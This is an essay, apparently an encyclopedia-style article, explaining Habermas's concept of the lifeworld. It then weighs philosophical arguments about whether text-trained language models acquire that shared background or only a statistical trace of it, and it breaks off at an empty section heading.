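# The lifeworld as shared background, and whether text-trained models possess one

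## What Habermas means by the lifeworld

In the social theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the lifeworld (German *Lebenswelt*) is the shared, taken-for-granted background from which people speak, act and understand one another. It includes things hardly anyone thinks to mention, such as how to end a phone call, that a dropped cup falls, and that a stranger may ask what time it is but not what someone earns. The word comes from Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live through it. Habermas used it in a new way in his two-volume work *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He described the lifeworld's inner structure in a 1988 essay, "Actions, Speech Acts, Linguistically Mediated Interactions, and the Lifeworld", which appears in English in *On the Pragmatics of Communication* (1998).

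Language models have given the concept a new use. A model trained to predict enormous amounts of human writing can often respond to a hint or supply a step that the user left out. One explanation is that it has acquired the background that people share. Another is that it has only a statistical trace of that background, meaning the regularities the background leaves in people's writing. Much of the dispute depends on what a background is, and Habermas gives an unusually definite answer.

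### Agreement and the risk of a no

Habermas distinguishes two ways in which people coordinate their plans. In communicative action, they reach an understanding that each could refuse for reasons. In strategic action, a person treats other people as conditions to influence for his own success. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a snowed-in road in a small town. Neighbours act communicatively if they talk the matter over, find that they all want the road clear, and agree to take turns clearing it. A rich recluse acts strategically if he gets the road cleared by calling the mayor and hinting that he may withhold a campaign donation.

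A hearer can refuse because a speaker makes claims. Habermas identifies three of these validity claims: that the statement is true, that the speaker has the right to make it, and that the speaker is sincere. Suppose someone asks an acquaintance to pass some money to a third person. She may reply that she will not be seeing the third person, that he has no right to ask this of her, or that he is joking. These replies reject the three claims in order. By asking, the speaker has guaranteed that he could give good reasons if she wanted them, and if she accepts, she takes on obligations too. A bank robber who shouts "Hands up!" gives no such guarantee. The cashier complies because of the gun, and the robber could give no reason that would convince someone who was not facing it.

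Critics have found this scheme too tidy. *Basic Concepts in Habermas's Theory of Communicative Action*, a chapter from a book on his theory of law, argues that it stretches ordinary usage to say that every utterance raises all three claims. Someone who asks for a glass of water presupposes that there is water within reach, but she hardly claims that there is. The chapter proposes a weaker version, in which a hearer can in principle challenge any utterance on all three grounds. For example, if a guest at a book party correctly lists five factual errors in the new book, another guest can still object that this is the wrong place to raise them, or that the first guest is merely jealous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* also questions whether there are only three grounds, since a hearer might reject an utterance for its volume or style. The concept of the lifeworld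 survives both objections, because all it needs from the theory of speech is that hearers can reject an utterance on more than one ground.

If every agreement depends on a hearer who could have refused, conversation looks like a poor way to hold a society together. Habermas describes what can happen after a refusal. The parties can resolve the disagreement on the spot. They can leave the disputed point open, which gives them less in common to build on. They can argue it out, which takes time and may settle nothing. They can stop talking, or one of them can resort to pressure. New experience also keeps upsetting old expectations, which creates new grounds for dispute. Habermas concedes that, seen this way, reaching agreement through language looks more like a source of disruption than of order.

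Habermas argues that people can keep talking to each other because most of what they say is never challenged. It relies on certainties that speaker and hearer already share. When they do argue, they dispute only a small part of what they would have to agree on, and a massive background consensus covers the rest.

People also need this background to understand what others are doing. Habermas imagines seeing a friend hurry along the far side of a street. An onlooker can see that she is hurrying, but not whether she is late for a train or a lecture, or thinks that someone is following her. In contrast, a person who gives an order or makes a promise shows by speaking which of these she is doing. But she shows it only to a hearer who takes part, who speaks her language and shares the lifeworld of its speakers. Someone who only observed the sounds could not tell what she was doing, just as the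 onlooker cannot tell why the friend is hurrying.

### Three layers of unspoken knowledge

Habermas excludes some unspoken knowledge from the lifeworld, including the ability to form grammatical sentences and some general communication skills, such as picking out an object to talk about or moving from acting to arguing. People use these skills without being able to state the rules, but the skills are universal. They let a speaker produce utterances of any kind, but they do not supply the particular things a group takes for granted. On this account, fluency alone is therefore not evidence that a person or machine has a lifeworld.

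Habermas calls all of this unspoken knowledge, including the universal skills, unthematic, meaning that people presuppose it in what they say or do without stating it or attending to it. He focuses here on the unthematic knowledge that forms the context of talk among particular people, and sorts it into three layers by how easily it can be made explicit.

The layer nearest the surface concerns the situation. Two people strolling in a park assume that they see the path, the trees and the weather in much the same way, and they make the same assumption, more vaguely, about the city and country around them. In Habermas's example, one of them remarks in a Frankfurt park that it is snowing in California. The other will accept this without question only if he already knows, say, that the speaker has just come back from San Francisco or works as a meteorologist, though neither of them mentions it.

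Another layer depends on the topic being discussed. People who share a language, a culture and a similar schooling can expect each other to find the same remarks trivial, surprising or hard to believe. Habermas uses his own lecture as an example. He expects academic colleagues in Madrid or Paris to raise different objections to his concept of the lifeworld than colleagues in Berkeley will.

A slight disturbance makes people aware of both of these. If a lecturer runs ten minutes over, or drifts from the concept of the lifeworld to his coming holiday, his listeners immediately notice expectations about lectures that they had held all along without thinking about them. Any of them could now put the expectation into words, and could have done so before if asked.

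The other two kinds of knowledge are rooted in the background knowledge of the lifeworld in the narrow sense. People rely on this background knowledge without having it in mind and cannot call it up at will, but they can bring out a piece of it with some method. Husserl recommended imagining the world changed in some respect and watching which expectations break. Searle (1978), in *Literal meaning*, did something similar with the sentence "the cat is on the mat" by imagining the cat and the mat in outer space. Without gravity to fix which way is down, it is unclear whether the cat is on the mat, the mat is on the cat, or the question makes sense at all. The words and grammar are the same, but the sentence has lost an assumption about bodies and surfaces that people on Earth rely on when they use it, without thinking to state it.

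Searle concluded from such cases that the literal meaning of a large number of sentences applies only relative to background assumptions, and that it would be impossible to write all of those assumptions into a sentence's meaning. Each assumption, once spelled out, depends on others. The gravity assumption is easy enough to state after Searle has pointed it out, but there are always further assumptions to state.

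Habermas adds that people must have had some intuitive grasp of levers since they first used certain tools in prehistory, but they discovered the law of the lever only after they began to question their everyday understanding methodically. Until then, they used levers well without anyone being able to explain how they worked.

### Certain, total and impenetrable

Habermas attributes three features to the deepest layer, one of which is immediate certainty. People live, speak and act from within this background and have no distance from it, so it does not occur to them that it might be wrong.

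From this he concludes that background knowledge is not knowledge in the strict sense. Knowledge, for Habermas, is fallible: whoever claims to know something makes a validity claim, which others can criticize and the speaker may have to defend with reasons. A piece of background involves no such claim until someone puts it into words. Until then nobody can criticize or justify it, so it lacks the fallibility that knowledge requires. Once expressed, it becomes ordinary, disputable knowledge and is no longer background. This is why such certainties hold until they suddenly collapse, instead of weakening gradually as doubts accumulate, the way a hypothesis does.

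In lectures at Princeton in 1971, Habermas had described the lifeworld's structures of meaning as existing only in the validity claims they contain, which people can confirm or reject. That makes the lifeworld sound like a vast store of unspoken statements. His later account suggests instead that it consists of certainties that become statements only when uttered. The difference bears directly on language models. If the background consists of unspoken statements, enough writing by enough people might record much of it. If it consists of certainties, a text records the statements they became when someone spoke, and the certainties themselves may have been of another kind.

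The next feature is totality. The centre of a lifeworld is the situation that the speakers share, not the speaker's body, as some phenomenologists held. Its borders are vague and recede as one approaches, so no one can reach and cross them. People order space around the centre as village, region, nation or world society, and time as generations, epochs or the course of a life. They can turn their attention to any part of the lifeworld, but only from another part of it.

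The last feature of the background is its holism. Habermas compares it to a thicket in which facts, norms and feelings are not yet separate. People readily tell these apart once something has gone wrong, but a philosopher who uses them to describe the background is bringing the categories in from outside.

This limits what anyone can find out about a lifeworld, including the theorist, who has one too. At the end of *The Theory of Communicative Action*, Habermas remarks that it takes an earthquake to show us that we had thought of the ground under our feet as unshakable, and that even then only a small segment comes loose. He sides with the American pragmatist Charles S. Peirce against René Descartes, who had proposed to doubt everything at once as an exercise. People cannot doubt their background at will; a real problem has to arise and force some part of it into the open. His historical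 example is the moral universalism of the prophetic religions, which broke the unquestioned hold of clan and tribal custom but then suffered so many relapses that it needed repeated renewal, down to the century of the death camps. He suggests that his own theory of the lifeworld may have become possible because markets and bureaucracies have pressed so far into everyday life that the lifeworld as a whole has come into question.

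Alfred Schutz, who brought Husserl's concept into sociology, wrote that people take their world for granted "until further notice". Strassheim (2017), in *Language and lifeworld*, notes that Habermas cites this formula but rejects the qualification, because he thinks the commonality of the lifeworld is more radical than that. Strassheim traces the disagreement to their views of language. Schutz thought that people use types, which are typical expectations that they treat as the same for everyone and revise when they have to. Habermas wanted rules that are, ideally, identical for all speakers in all situations, because he saw no other way to explain how people with different outlooks understand one another.

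Strassheim uses everyday sentences to argue against the rules. Someone who hears "I feel sick" has to know who is speaking to know what would make the sentence true. A rule for the word "I" may cover that case, but words such as "here" cannot easily be handled the same way. He concludes that rules of language would be insufficient and unreliable in every use, and that a lifeworld cannot rest on them or make up for what they lack.

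The objection damages Habermas's theory of language more than his account of the background, because he agrees that even deep certainties can give way. But he denies that people can call them into question at will. Schutz's actors can question a type whenever the case requires it, whereas for Habermas events have to prompt the questioning. The choice between Schutz and Habermas matters more for the question of how far the background must be shared. If people understand one another through flexible types, they need not all have exactly the same background, and a newcomer, human or otherwise, could have more or less of it.

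### What Habermas took from Husserl

Husserl made the lifeworld a theme of his last major work, *The Crisis of European Sciences*. He argued that natural scientists measure and idealize the world, and in time come to treat the resulting picture as the only reality. They forget that they began from the everyday world, where people handle things and find their way about, and that scientific theories still get their meaning from it. Husserl used the word "lifeworld" in at least two ways. Sometimes he meant the familiar surroundings of a particular culture, in which case there are many lifeworlds. At other times he meant the single horizon within which all of us take ourselves and everything else to exist.

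Habermas agrees with Husserl that science grows out of the lifeworld and depends on it, and he takes from him the idea of unthematic knowledge. But he rejects Husserl's starting point, the individual consciousness. Husserl tried to show how that consciousness arrives at a world in common with others. On his account, I perceive a body that resembles mine, credit it with an inner life like mine, and take its harmonious behaviour as confirmation. Habermas objects that this assumes what it should explain. To see another person's movements as harmonious, as gestures that make sense, I must already know what such gestures mean, and I could only have learned that along with other people.

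Habermas's second argument concerns Husserl's account, in which I grasp another person's view of the world by imagining how things would look from where she stands. Two views of a tree from different sides can always be fitted together, and they never contradict each other as two people's opinions do. But to have a world in common, people have to bring their opinions, the claims others can disagree with, into some kind of agreement. So Habermas begins from communication. He introduces the lifeworld as the complement of communicative action, the background that people must already share when they try to reach an understanding. On this definition, a background that belonged to only one mind would not count as a lifeworld, however rich and accurate it was.

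He also rejects the sharp contrast between an idealizing science and a naive everyday life. Someone who says over breakfast that the train leaves at nine claims that this is true for anybody. Ordinary talk already contains standards that go beyond local custom, so people can criticize parts of their own lifeworld from inside it, without relying on a philosopher who has stepped out of the world.

### Culture, society and personality

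Habermas divides the lifeworld into culture, society and personality. The lifeworld has no parts for people in conversation, and these three appear only when a social scientist stands, as Habermas puts it, behind the actor's back and looks at speakers as products of their traditions, groups and upbringing. Culture is the stock of knowledge people draw on to interpret what they talk about, and he counts books and documents among its embodiments. Society consists of the legitimate orders through which people regulate who belongs to which group and maintain solidarity. Personality covers the motives and abilities that enable someone to speak and act and to remain a recognizable person.

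The three depend on one another, and everyday talk maintains them all. When a mother explains to her son why he has to apologize to a neighbour, she passes on a piece of culture, mends a relationship and helps to form his character in the same few sentences. The knowledge, the relationship and the habits of speech she draws on came to her through earlier conversations of this sort. A person who turns to strategic action still has his lifeworld as a background, but he no longer uses it to reach agreement with others.

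Habermas thought phenomenologists had reduced the lifeworld to culture. His objection matters for any comparison with machines, because culture is the component that looks most like information. Someone could know every interpretation current in a society yet belong to none of its groups and have none of the motives its members acquire growing up.

The concept covers so much that it is hard to use consistently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it important if somewhat slippery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two uses. The first refers to the background stock described so far, and this is the sense relevant to whether a language model has a lifeworld. The second refers to a region of society, made up of family life, everyday life and civil society, which Habermas contrasts with the economy and the state administration, where money and power coordinate what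 people do. His warning that these systems may "colonize" the lifeworld relies largely on the second use.

### How a text-trained model is made

A text-trained model is a language model whose abilities come mainly from predicting human text. Its developers cut a very large collection of writing into short pieces, mostly words and parts of words. In pretraining, the first stage, a network containing billions of adjustable numbers receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every piece that might come next. The training program then shifts the numbers slightly to make the piece that actually follows more probable next time, and repeats this across the whole collection. The network picks up whatever regularities lower its error, without being given a grammar or a list of facts. Since people write from a background, some of those regularities are effects of things that the writers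 never mention. Post-training then shapes the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent, for instance by training it on examples of good answers and on people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

The leading models of 2026 are "text-trained" in the sense that text is the main source of their abilities, but it is no longer the only one. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, lists images as well as text among the web data behind Claude Opus 5. It describes the training data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as a mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic (computer-generated) data, so some of the text may not come from human writers. Models also learn through a kind of post-training in which they attempt tasks, such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem. A checking procedure scores each result, and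 the training program makes the steps that led to a good score more likely. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that gains in capability come increasingly from post-training, including the refinement of models for specific tasks. A model that has run many programs and learned from the results has had more to learn from than other people's descriptions, even if it has never handled a physical object.

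### Five questions

Habermas writes that in the background of the lifeworld, convictions about something are fused with relying on something, being moved by something and knowing how to do something. This makes it possible to compare a text-trained model with a person on each of the four points. A man crossing a familiar street at a green light believes that the drivers will stop, and he relies on it, since he steps off the kerb without looking at each of them. If the light had been red and a child had been standing next to him, he would have felt that he ought to wait. He also knows how to cross, including how fast to walk and how to pass the people coming the other way. He does not think of these as four separate things, and it would take an accident or an argument to make him separate them.

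A model might have some of these elements without the others. It could have the convictions but lack the skill, or be able to state a norm that doesn't affect its behavior. Examining the elements one at a time is the only way to bring evidence to bear, though it goes somewhat against Habermas's account, in which they separate only under pressure. A system that passed on each element singly might still not have them in the fused form in which people do. Together with Habermas's demand that the background be shared, the four elements lead to five questions. Do models know the things that people believe and leave unsaid? Can they have know-how (the practical ability to do something, as distinct from the knowledge that something is so) without a body? Do they rely on their background as certain and as a whole, or does it shift with the wording of a prompt? Whose background is it, and do the people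 who talk with a model share it? And when a model can say what a norm requires, does the norm affect what the model does?

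## The case that text carries the shared background

Someone who thinks that a text-trained model acquires the lifeworld can start from Habermas's point that books and documents embody cultural knowledge. This knowledge can spread between peoples and outlast the societies that produced it, as the world religions have. Institutions and personalities are more closely tied to particular places and bodies, but Habermas holds that they too embody meanings, which people can put back into ordinary language. If he is right, a very large collection of ordinary language should contain much of what a society takes for granted.

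He also says that knowledge of the world and knowledge of language are integrated in the background. A child who learns how people use the word "promise" also learns what someone who promises owes to others. A defender of the position infers that a model cannot learn to use words as people do without picking up much of what people know.

The position holds that writing carries the shared background and that training on writing gives models that background. The first claim is much easier to defend.

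### The "objective mind"

Habermas came closer to the subject of machines in an argument about free will in *Between Naturalism and Religion*, and *AI Enters Public Discourse* (Monti, 2024) collects the relevant passages. He distinguishes the "subjective mind" of an individual from an "objective mind", the public stock of meanings that people have built up by dealing with one another. This stock exists in material symbols. It grew out of exchanges between intelligent animals who could take each other's perspective, and it has since become relatively independent of any individual. Each newcomer's mind develops by growing into it.

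Habermas even says that the objective mind "programs" the individual brain. But he objects when the comparison of minds with computers depicts an isolated mind running its own software, because this leaves out that people acquire their ways of thinking among other people.

Monti observes that language models partly escape the objection because they learn their abilities from web pages, books and journals, rather than having developers write them in advance. These texts belong to the same shared stock of symbols that Habermas thinks shapes a person's brain. Monti goes on to deny that models are anchored in any lifeworld, but his premise that they learn from this shared stock is the most useful thing a defender can take from Habermas.

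This argument only partly supports the claim that text carries the shared background. In the passages Monti quotes, the objective mind shapes people while they take part in shared practices, where others make claims on them and they have to take a position. During pretraining, a model receives the symbols, but nobody contradicts it or expects an answer. A model and a child could therefore learn different things from the material they have in common.

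### How an unstated premise affects prediction

The prediction task itself gives a reason to think that a model learns more than the sentences it reads. Suppose that a collection of stories contains the words "she let go of the cup" many times, and that one of three continuations always follows. In 60 percent of cases it is "it broke", in 39 percent "she caught it", and in 1 percent "it floated". (The numbers are invented.)

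Training scores a predictor by the probability it assigned to the actual continuation. The penalty, called the loss, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that probability, measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit if the predictor assigned a probability of one half, and 2 bits if it assigned one quarter. The table compares a predictor whose probabilities match the stories with one that treats all three continuations as equally likely.

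| Continuation | Share of cases | Loss if the predictor matches the stories | Loss if it treats all three alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| "it broke" | 0.60 | 0.74 bits | 1.58 bits |
| "she caught it" | 0.39 | 1.36 bits | 1.58 bits |
| "it floated" | 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Average over all cases | | 1.04 bits | 1.58 bits |

The matching predictor does badly on the rare floating cup, but its average loss is still about half a bit lower. No predictor given only these words can average below 1.04 bits. Training lowers the loss, so it pushes the network towards the matching probabilities. None of the stories had to say that cups fall, because their writers' knowledge of it already limited what they could sensibly write next.

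Counting which words follow "cup" would achieve the same result only until the setting changed. Searle imagined his cat and mat in outer space to expose the assumption of gravity, and science fiction puts cups there too. Suppose an earlier page has put the woman aboard a space station, and in such stories the cup floats in 90 percent of cases, she catches it in 8 percent and it breaks in 2 percent. A predictor that keeps the probabilities it learned from stories set on Earth has an average loss of 6.10 bits, while one that adjusts to the setting has an average loss of 0.54. To do well in both settings, a network needs something inside it that responds to whether there is gravity. It also has to apply this to plates, keys and spilled coffee, because there are far too many combinations of objects and settings to store one by one.

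Norms leave the same kind of trace in text. If a character in a novel asks a stranger what she earns, the next sentence is more likely to report an awkward silence than a salary. The author has no reason to state the rule against asking, but a model that has not learned the rule will give the silence too low a probability.

Defenders can argue that the certainties behind people's statements also affect which statements people put next to each other, and that a model trained to predict text learns from those patterns. This answers the worry that text preserves the statements but loses the certainties. Searle thought it would be impossible to write out all the assumptions on which a sentence depends. A network doesn't have to write them out, because it stores what it learns as numerical weights, not as a list of propositions. What it has learned shows only in which continuations it makes more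 likely.

People tend to write about the unusual and leave out the obvious. This reporting bias limits the argument even on its own terms, because a premise affects the training loss only as often as it affects what people write. Some premises therefore show up in writing far less than they matter in life.

### Language as a collective world model

Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Emergent Communication*, extend this line of thought from single assumptions to everything a model seems to know. Researchers use the term "world model" for the private model that an agent builds from its own senses and movements to predict what will happen and plan what to do. They also use it for an impersonal body of knowledge about what exists and how things are related. The paper starts from the puzzle of how a system without a body could acquire the private kind, or how a system without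 access to the world could acquire the impersonal kind.

Taniguchi and colleagues propose the collective world model hypothesis. People with bodies build private models of the world and talk to one another, and over time their language comes to represent these models collectively. A language model then learns a statistical approximation of what the language represents. They call its knowledge "pseudo-objective" because it looks objective as a result of pooling so many points of view.

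Taniguchi and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form by applying a single agent's method of inference to a whole society. The single agent has a model of how each action changes the hidden state of the world and what it will observe in each state. It uses this model, along with its past observations and actions, to estimate how probable each hidden state is. On their account, the many agents in a society, each with its own internal states, jointly reduce their errors in predicting the world without a central authority doing the calculation, and a shared language emerges as they do so. A language model then decodes the internal states that society has encoded in language.

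The signalling game, a simpler formula from earlier research, makes "encode" and "decode" precise. A sender observes something and sends a message, and a receiver tries to reconstruct the observation. Their joint score is the average logarithm of the probability that the receiver assigns to what the sender actually observed. This is the measure from the cup example with the sign reversed, so a higher score is better and means that the messages carry more information about what senders see. Taniguchi and colleagues consider the game too narrow to explain a language because it has two players in fixed roles, and they propose their own framework for whole populations.

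The comparison also shows a weakness in the hypothesis. The score in the signalling game depends on what the sender saw, while the score in pretraining depends on the next piece of text. Because pretraining never checks a language model against the observations behind the messages it receives, the model could in principle develop a different internal structure that predicts the text equally well. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence conflicts. Some researchers have found that models represent places and times internally, and others have found that models are unreliable at simulating how a world changes.

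Habermas would welcome the idea that shared knowledge comes from communication. But he would object to deriving a shared world from private minds, a criticism he also made of Husserl.

### One world or a world within

Taniguchi and colleagues hold that a model's knowledge derives from the world that people live in. Fazi, by contrast, argues in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025) that a model constructs "a representational world within", because it has no direct access to anything outside its text. She first set out this view in 2024. The inner world consists of relations among the long lists of numbers that the network uses to represent pieces of text. Fazi considers the outputs real language and firmly rejects the claim that they are fake. But she thinks that they do not refer to our world, and that the model's standard for them is coherence with the rest of its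 representations.

If she is right, a model may have a background, but it is not ours. The media theorist Shane Denson disputes this in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, using an argument that the American philosopher Donald Davidson made in 1974. Davidson argued against the idea that people with very different languages or theories live in different worlds. He held that we can recognize something as a language only if we can interpret much of it, and that we can begin to interpret speakers only by assuming that they agree with us about most things. Without that agreement, we could not identify where they disagree with us.

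Denson applies this to models' false statements, usually called hallucinations. When a model invents a court case, a lawyer can recognize the invention only because she takes the rest of the text to be about courts and judges as she knows them. Readers who treat the outputs as language already treat them as being about the one world there is.

Denson does not think that a model believes anything, so he has to explain how its sentences come to be about the world. In his account, training breaks the connection between any one writer's belief and any one output, but the beliefs of all the writers, who have bodies and live much as the reader does, together still shape the outputs. People act as the model's external senses. Fazi had written that a model can connect the English "sea" with the Italian "mare" but will not relate either word to childhood summers on the Mediterranean. Denson asks whether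 a model trained on enough writing by people from that coast would be worse at making that association than most speakers of English or Italian, who did not grow up there either.

In her reply, Fazi says that hallucinations are errors only for the people who read them. For the model, an invented citation is a probable continuation like any other. People and models exchange tokens, which are pieces of text, but they need not share a view of what exists. She distinguishes three worlds: the human one, the machine's, and a third that the two might construct together, as people would have to do with visitors from another planet. She also thinks Davidson misread his opponents. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science he criticized, came to hold that only particular groups of terms resist translation, which does not require two whole languages to be mutually untranslatable.

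Fazi is right that only someone with a standard of truth can call a sentence an error. But it is hard to see why a self-contained world would so often produce correct directions and usable translations in ours, unless its structure comes from what people wrote about the world they live in. Denson explains this better. His argument from Davidson, however, is only about what readers must assume. A traveller must also assume that a phrase book is about the country she is visiting, but nobody concludes from this that the phrase book has a background. Denson himself stops well short of claiming that people and machines are equal. He suggests that "poor in world", a phrase the German philosopher Martin Heidegger used of animals, may suit models better.

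### Culture as a machine

Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German literature at New York University, agrees with Fazi that language has a logic of its own. His book *Language Machines* (2025) revives structuralism, the theory that a sign gets its meaning from its relations to all the other signs in a system. Farrell (2025) explains in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* that Weatherby treats language models as a working demonstration of the theory, because they produce coherent language after learning only how signs relate to one another. Weatherby therefore rejects what he calls the ladder of reference, the assumption that words have meaning because some of them, at the bottom, are attached to things, and he describes the models as "culture, as a machine".

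In an interview with Robin Manley, Weatherby calls text the place where culture is "most obviously deposited", and says that models give the first quantitative access, however partial, to culture as a whole. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, reports the claim in similarly modest terms, as an incomplete map of culture. He also complains that the book's discussion of language in general seems to be about Indo-European languages, and that its examples come from English and German.

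One of Weatherby's examples, quoted by Farrell, comes close to Habermas's topic-dependent layer of unspoken knowledge, the expectations that people with a similar education bring to a subject. A model gave a good account of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a famous work of critical theory. When asked about a much less famous book by Weatherby's colleague Matthew Handelman, on mathematics and the group of thinkers behind that work, it kept bringing in the idea that mathematics is socially constructed, which is not Handelman's view. Weatherby guesses that scholars in the area very often say this about mathematics, and that far-right writers who attack the group also attribute the idea to them. If so, the model had learned which ideas usually appear together in these discussions well enough to add this one unasked, though a careful reader of the book would have noticed that Handelman disagreed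 with it.

Weatherby's argument strongly supports the claim that text carries culture, but it gives much less support to the claim that a model acquires a lifeworld. On his view, a system of signs can generate new sentences without containing anyone who believes or relies on anything. He says language models have captured language but not intelligence, and he suspects that the idea of intelligence is incoherent.

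Farrell reaches a similar position from social science in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which places models in the same class as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have accumulated. A market price compresses a vast number of facts about supply and demand into one figure, which a buyer can act on without knowing the facts. A model likewise compresses a body of writing. It loses detail, and it tends to be more accurate about situations that are common in the writing than about rare or new ones. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing indirectly on thousands of earlier applicants and benefits from their sense of how much self-praise is acceptable, although perhaps none of them ever stated the rule.

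In a March 2026 talk that the economist Brad DeLong reposted, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, a co-author, argued that generative AI is mechanized tradition. Models write by formula, he said, but much of human culture is formulaic too, and formulas are how traditions are handed down.

Farrell and colleagues do not think that this makes a model resemble a member of the culture. They write that people perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set new goals, whereas a model has no conception of truth and falsity and simply samples text. Farrell and Shalizi repeated in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, that it is a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. "Simply samples text" is a poor description of models that developers have also trained on whether the programs the models write run. But the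 main point still holds, because a user can draw on other people's background through a model, as a reader does through a library, whether or not the model has a background itself.

### Predicting a background and having one

A historian of early modern Europe may be able to predict how villagers would have reacted to an accusation of witchcraft, including whom they would have suspected first and what they would have counted as proof. She does not believe in witches, and she treats the villagers' certainty as a fact about them. She can predict what their background led them to do without sharing that part of it.

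A text predictor is often in her position. Its training collection includes writers who take for granted that prayers are answered and others who take for granted that they are not. The predictor achieves the lowest loss by working out which sort of writer produced the text. Training therefore rewards a network for representing many backgrounds and gives it no extra reward for relying on one of them.

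A defender can reasonably reply that the historian understands the villagers only because she shares most of their background, including that fire burns and that neighbours hold grudges. Where practically all writers agree, a predictor has no alternatives to choose between. Its predictions about kitchens, weddings and earthquakes all assume that cups fall, without that ever being at issue. This is at least similar to the way Habermas thinks people rely on their certainties. But the historian also trusts the floor to hold her when she walks to the archive. The argument about training loss doesn't show that a model depends on its assumptions in this way, because it concerns only which words the model expects.

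Culture is only one of the three components of the lifeworld, alongside society and personality. Laws, letters and diaries put relations and motives into writing too, as a defender can point out. But someone who reads another person's lease learns what the tenant owes without owing it. A model can learn from text which obligations people have, but text alone does not place anyone under them.

Fuchs, in *Reason and Communication*, quotes a late passage from Habermas about a circular process in which people draw on the lifeworld when they deal with one another, and renew it by interpreting new situations and learning from them. Weatherby notes that models do not train during their conversations, so a user is always consulting a cross-section of language from some recent date. If a mother tells her son that his apology to the neighbour was tactless, he may apologize differently for the rest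 of his life. If a user tells a model the same thing, the rest of that conversation changes, but later conversations change only if the product keeps a note or the developer trains on the exchange.

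## The case that a model has only a trace of it

Monti grants that models learn from the public stock of meanings that shapes people's minds, but he denies that this gives them a lifeworld. Countless people wrote the training text, each from within a lifeworld, but in his view the trained model produces new text without being anchored in any of those lifeworlds.

Monti uses the three validity claims to explain what the anchor does. A claim to truth relies on the speaker's relation to the natural world, a claim to rightness on her relation to other people, and a claim to sincerity on her relation to her own experience. Suppose a woman tells her neighbour that his gutter is leaking, that he ought to repair it, and that she is worried about her cellar. If he doubts the leak, she can take him outside and point to it. If he asks why the repair is his job, she can remind him of what they agreed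 when he moved in. If he suspects she is exaggerating her worry, he can see whether she has moved her boxes upstairs.

A chatbot could write all three sentences. But the truth claim would derive from claims in its training text, because the chatbot has no experience to check them against. It isn't anyone's neighbour, so it has no agreement to appeal to, and it does nothing besides write, so nobody can compare its words with its conduct. Monti concludes that models have only a "structurally derivative" communicative competence. Communicative competence is his term, after Habermas, for the know-how people use to address one another and understand what others say to them.

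Monti also explains why readers can still make sense of the output. Habermas held that to understand a text, a reader has to see why its author thought its statements were justified. Someone reading a model's output proceeds as if it had an author with such reasons. A historian puzzled by an obscure passage in an old letter can ask how the writer might have defended it, but an obscure passage from a model may have no reasons behind it to recover.

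Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, partly revises this account. He now calls chatbots "linguistic machines", which perform impressively in conversation without being communicative agents. One reason is that they lack a lifeworld. The other is that they cannot, as people can, change course in response to reasons or question the rules they have been following. If developers ban a word, Monti writes, a chatbot can neither use it nor contest the ban. A chatbot may also persuade a user, but the user cannot persuade the chatbot, even if it prints that it has been persuaded.

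Some of these points are out of date. A current model can state objections to a rule in its instructions but cannot repeal it, and many employees are in the same position. Models that work as agents also run programs and change files, so a user can compare what an agent reports with what it did, which is at least a partial test of sincerity. The point about rightness is less dated, because running programs does not make a model a member of a community.

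### Context and co-text

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt distinguishes the context of a sentence from its co-text. Context is everything that bears on the sentence's meaning, including the situation, the people involved and the world they live in, while co-text is only the text around it. When one colleague tells another "This is a very insightful paper," the remark can be praise or sarcasm, and the listener usually knows which from the speaker's face and their history together. According to Durt, a language model has only co-text, because it computes only how pieces of text relate to one another.

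Durt uses the distinction to answer an argument by the computer scientist Christopher Manning. Manning argues that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, has grasped part of the word's meaning. He infers that models, which learn a huge network of such connections, learn meanings too. Durt replies that the comparison helps only a person who already knows something about oboes, India and playing music. A reader who knew how all the characters in a Chinese book combine, but not what any of them meant, would gain little from another definition in Chinese. A single example can be enough for a child learning the word "cat", because she has already met the animal and understands a good deal of what adults are doing when they show her things.

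Durt also thinks that adding cameras and motors would change nothing fundamental, because the model would receive their signals as more data related to other data, and so as more co-text. But the same argument would apply to people. The optic nerve could also be described as delivering only signals related to other signals, and nobody concludes that people are cut off from what they see. So the form in which information arrives cannot be what separates a model from the world. Durt's stronger point is that things matter to a child before she has any words, which leads towards the view that the background is bodily know-how.

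He concedes that co-text can make up for much of the missing context. Durt, Froese and Fuchs explain how in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*. When someone starts a sentence, grammar and sense narrow what can follow, and the speaker draws the next words from a repertoire of familiar sequences without searching for them. Because so much of what people say and write follows patterns, a model can rearrange the patterns into text that makes new sense to a reader. The model captures the "statistical contours" of people's efforts to make sense of things, but only partially, since most languages have no written form and writing records only some of what happens when people talk.

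Durt and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, on experiences that had seemed strange or unfamiliar. GPT-3's answer described growing anxiety and intrusive thoughts about the virus, unlike anything the respondent had known before. A reader easily sympathizes, even though no person had these experiences. Durt and colleagues conclude that patterns in human language explain the model's performance better than any similarity between models and people.

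That is a good reason not to infer an inner life from a moving paragraph. It is a weaker reason to deny that a model has a background, because where an ability came from doesn't settle what it now consists of. A network that predicts that cups will float in stories set on a space station learned this from patterns in writing, but it has still learned something about gravity.

### Tradition and the risk of being changed

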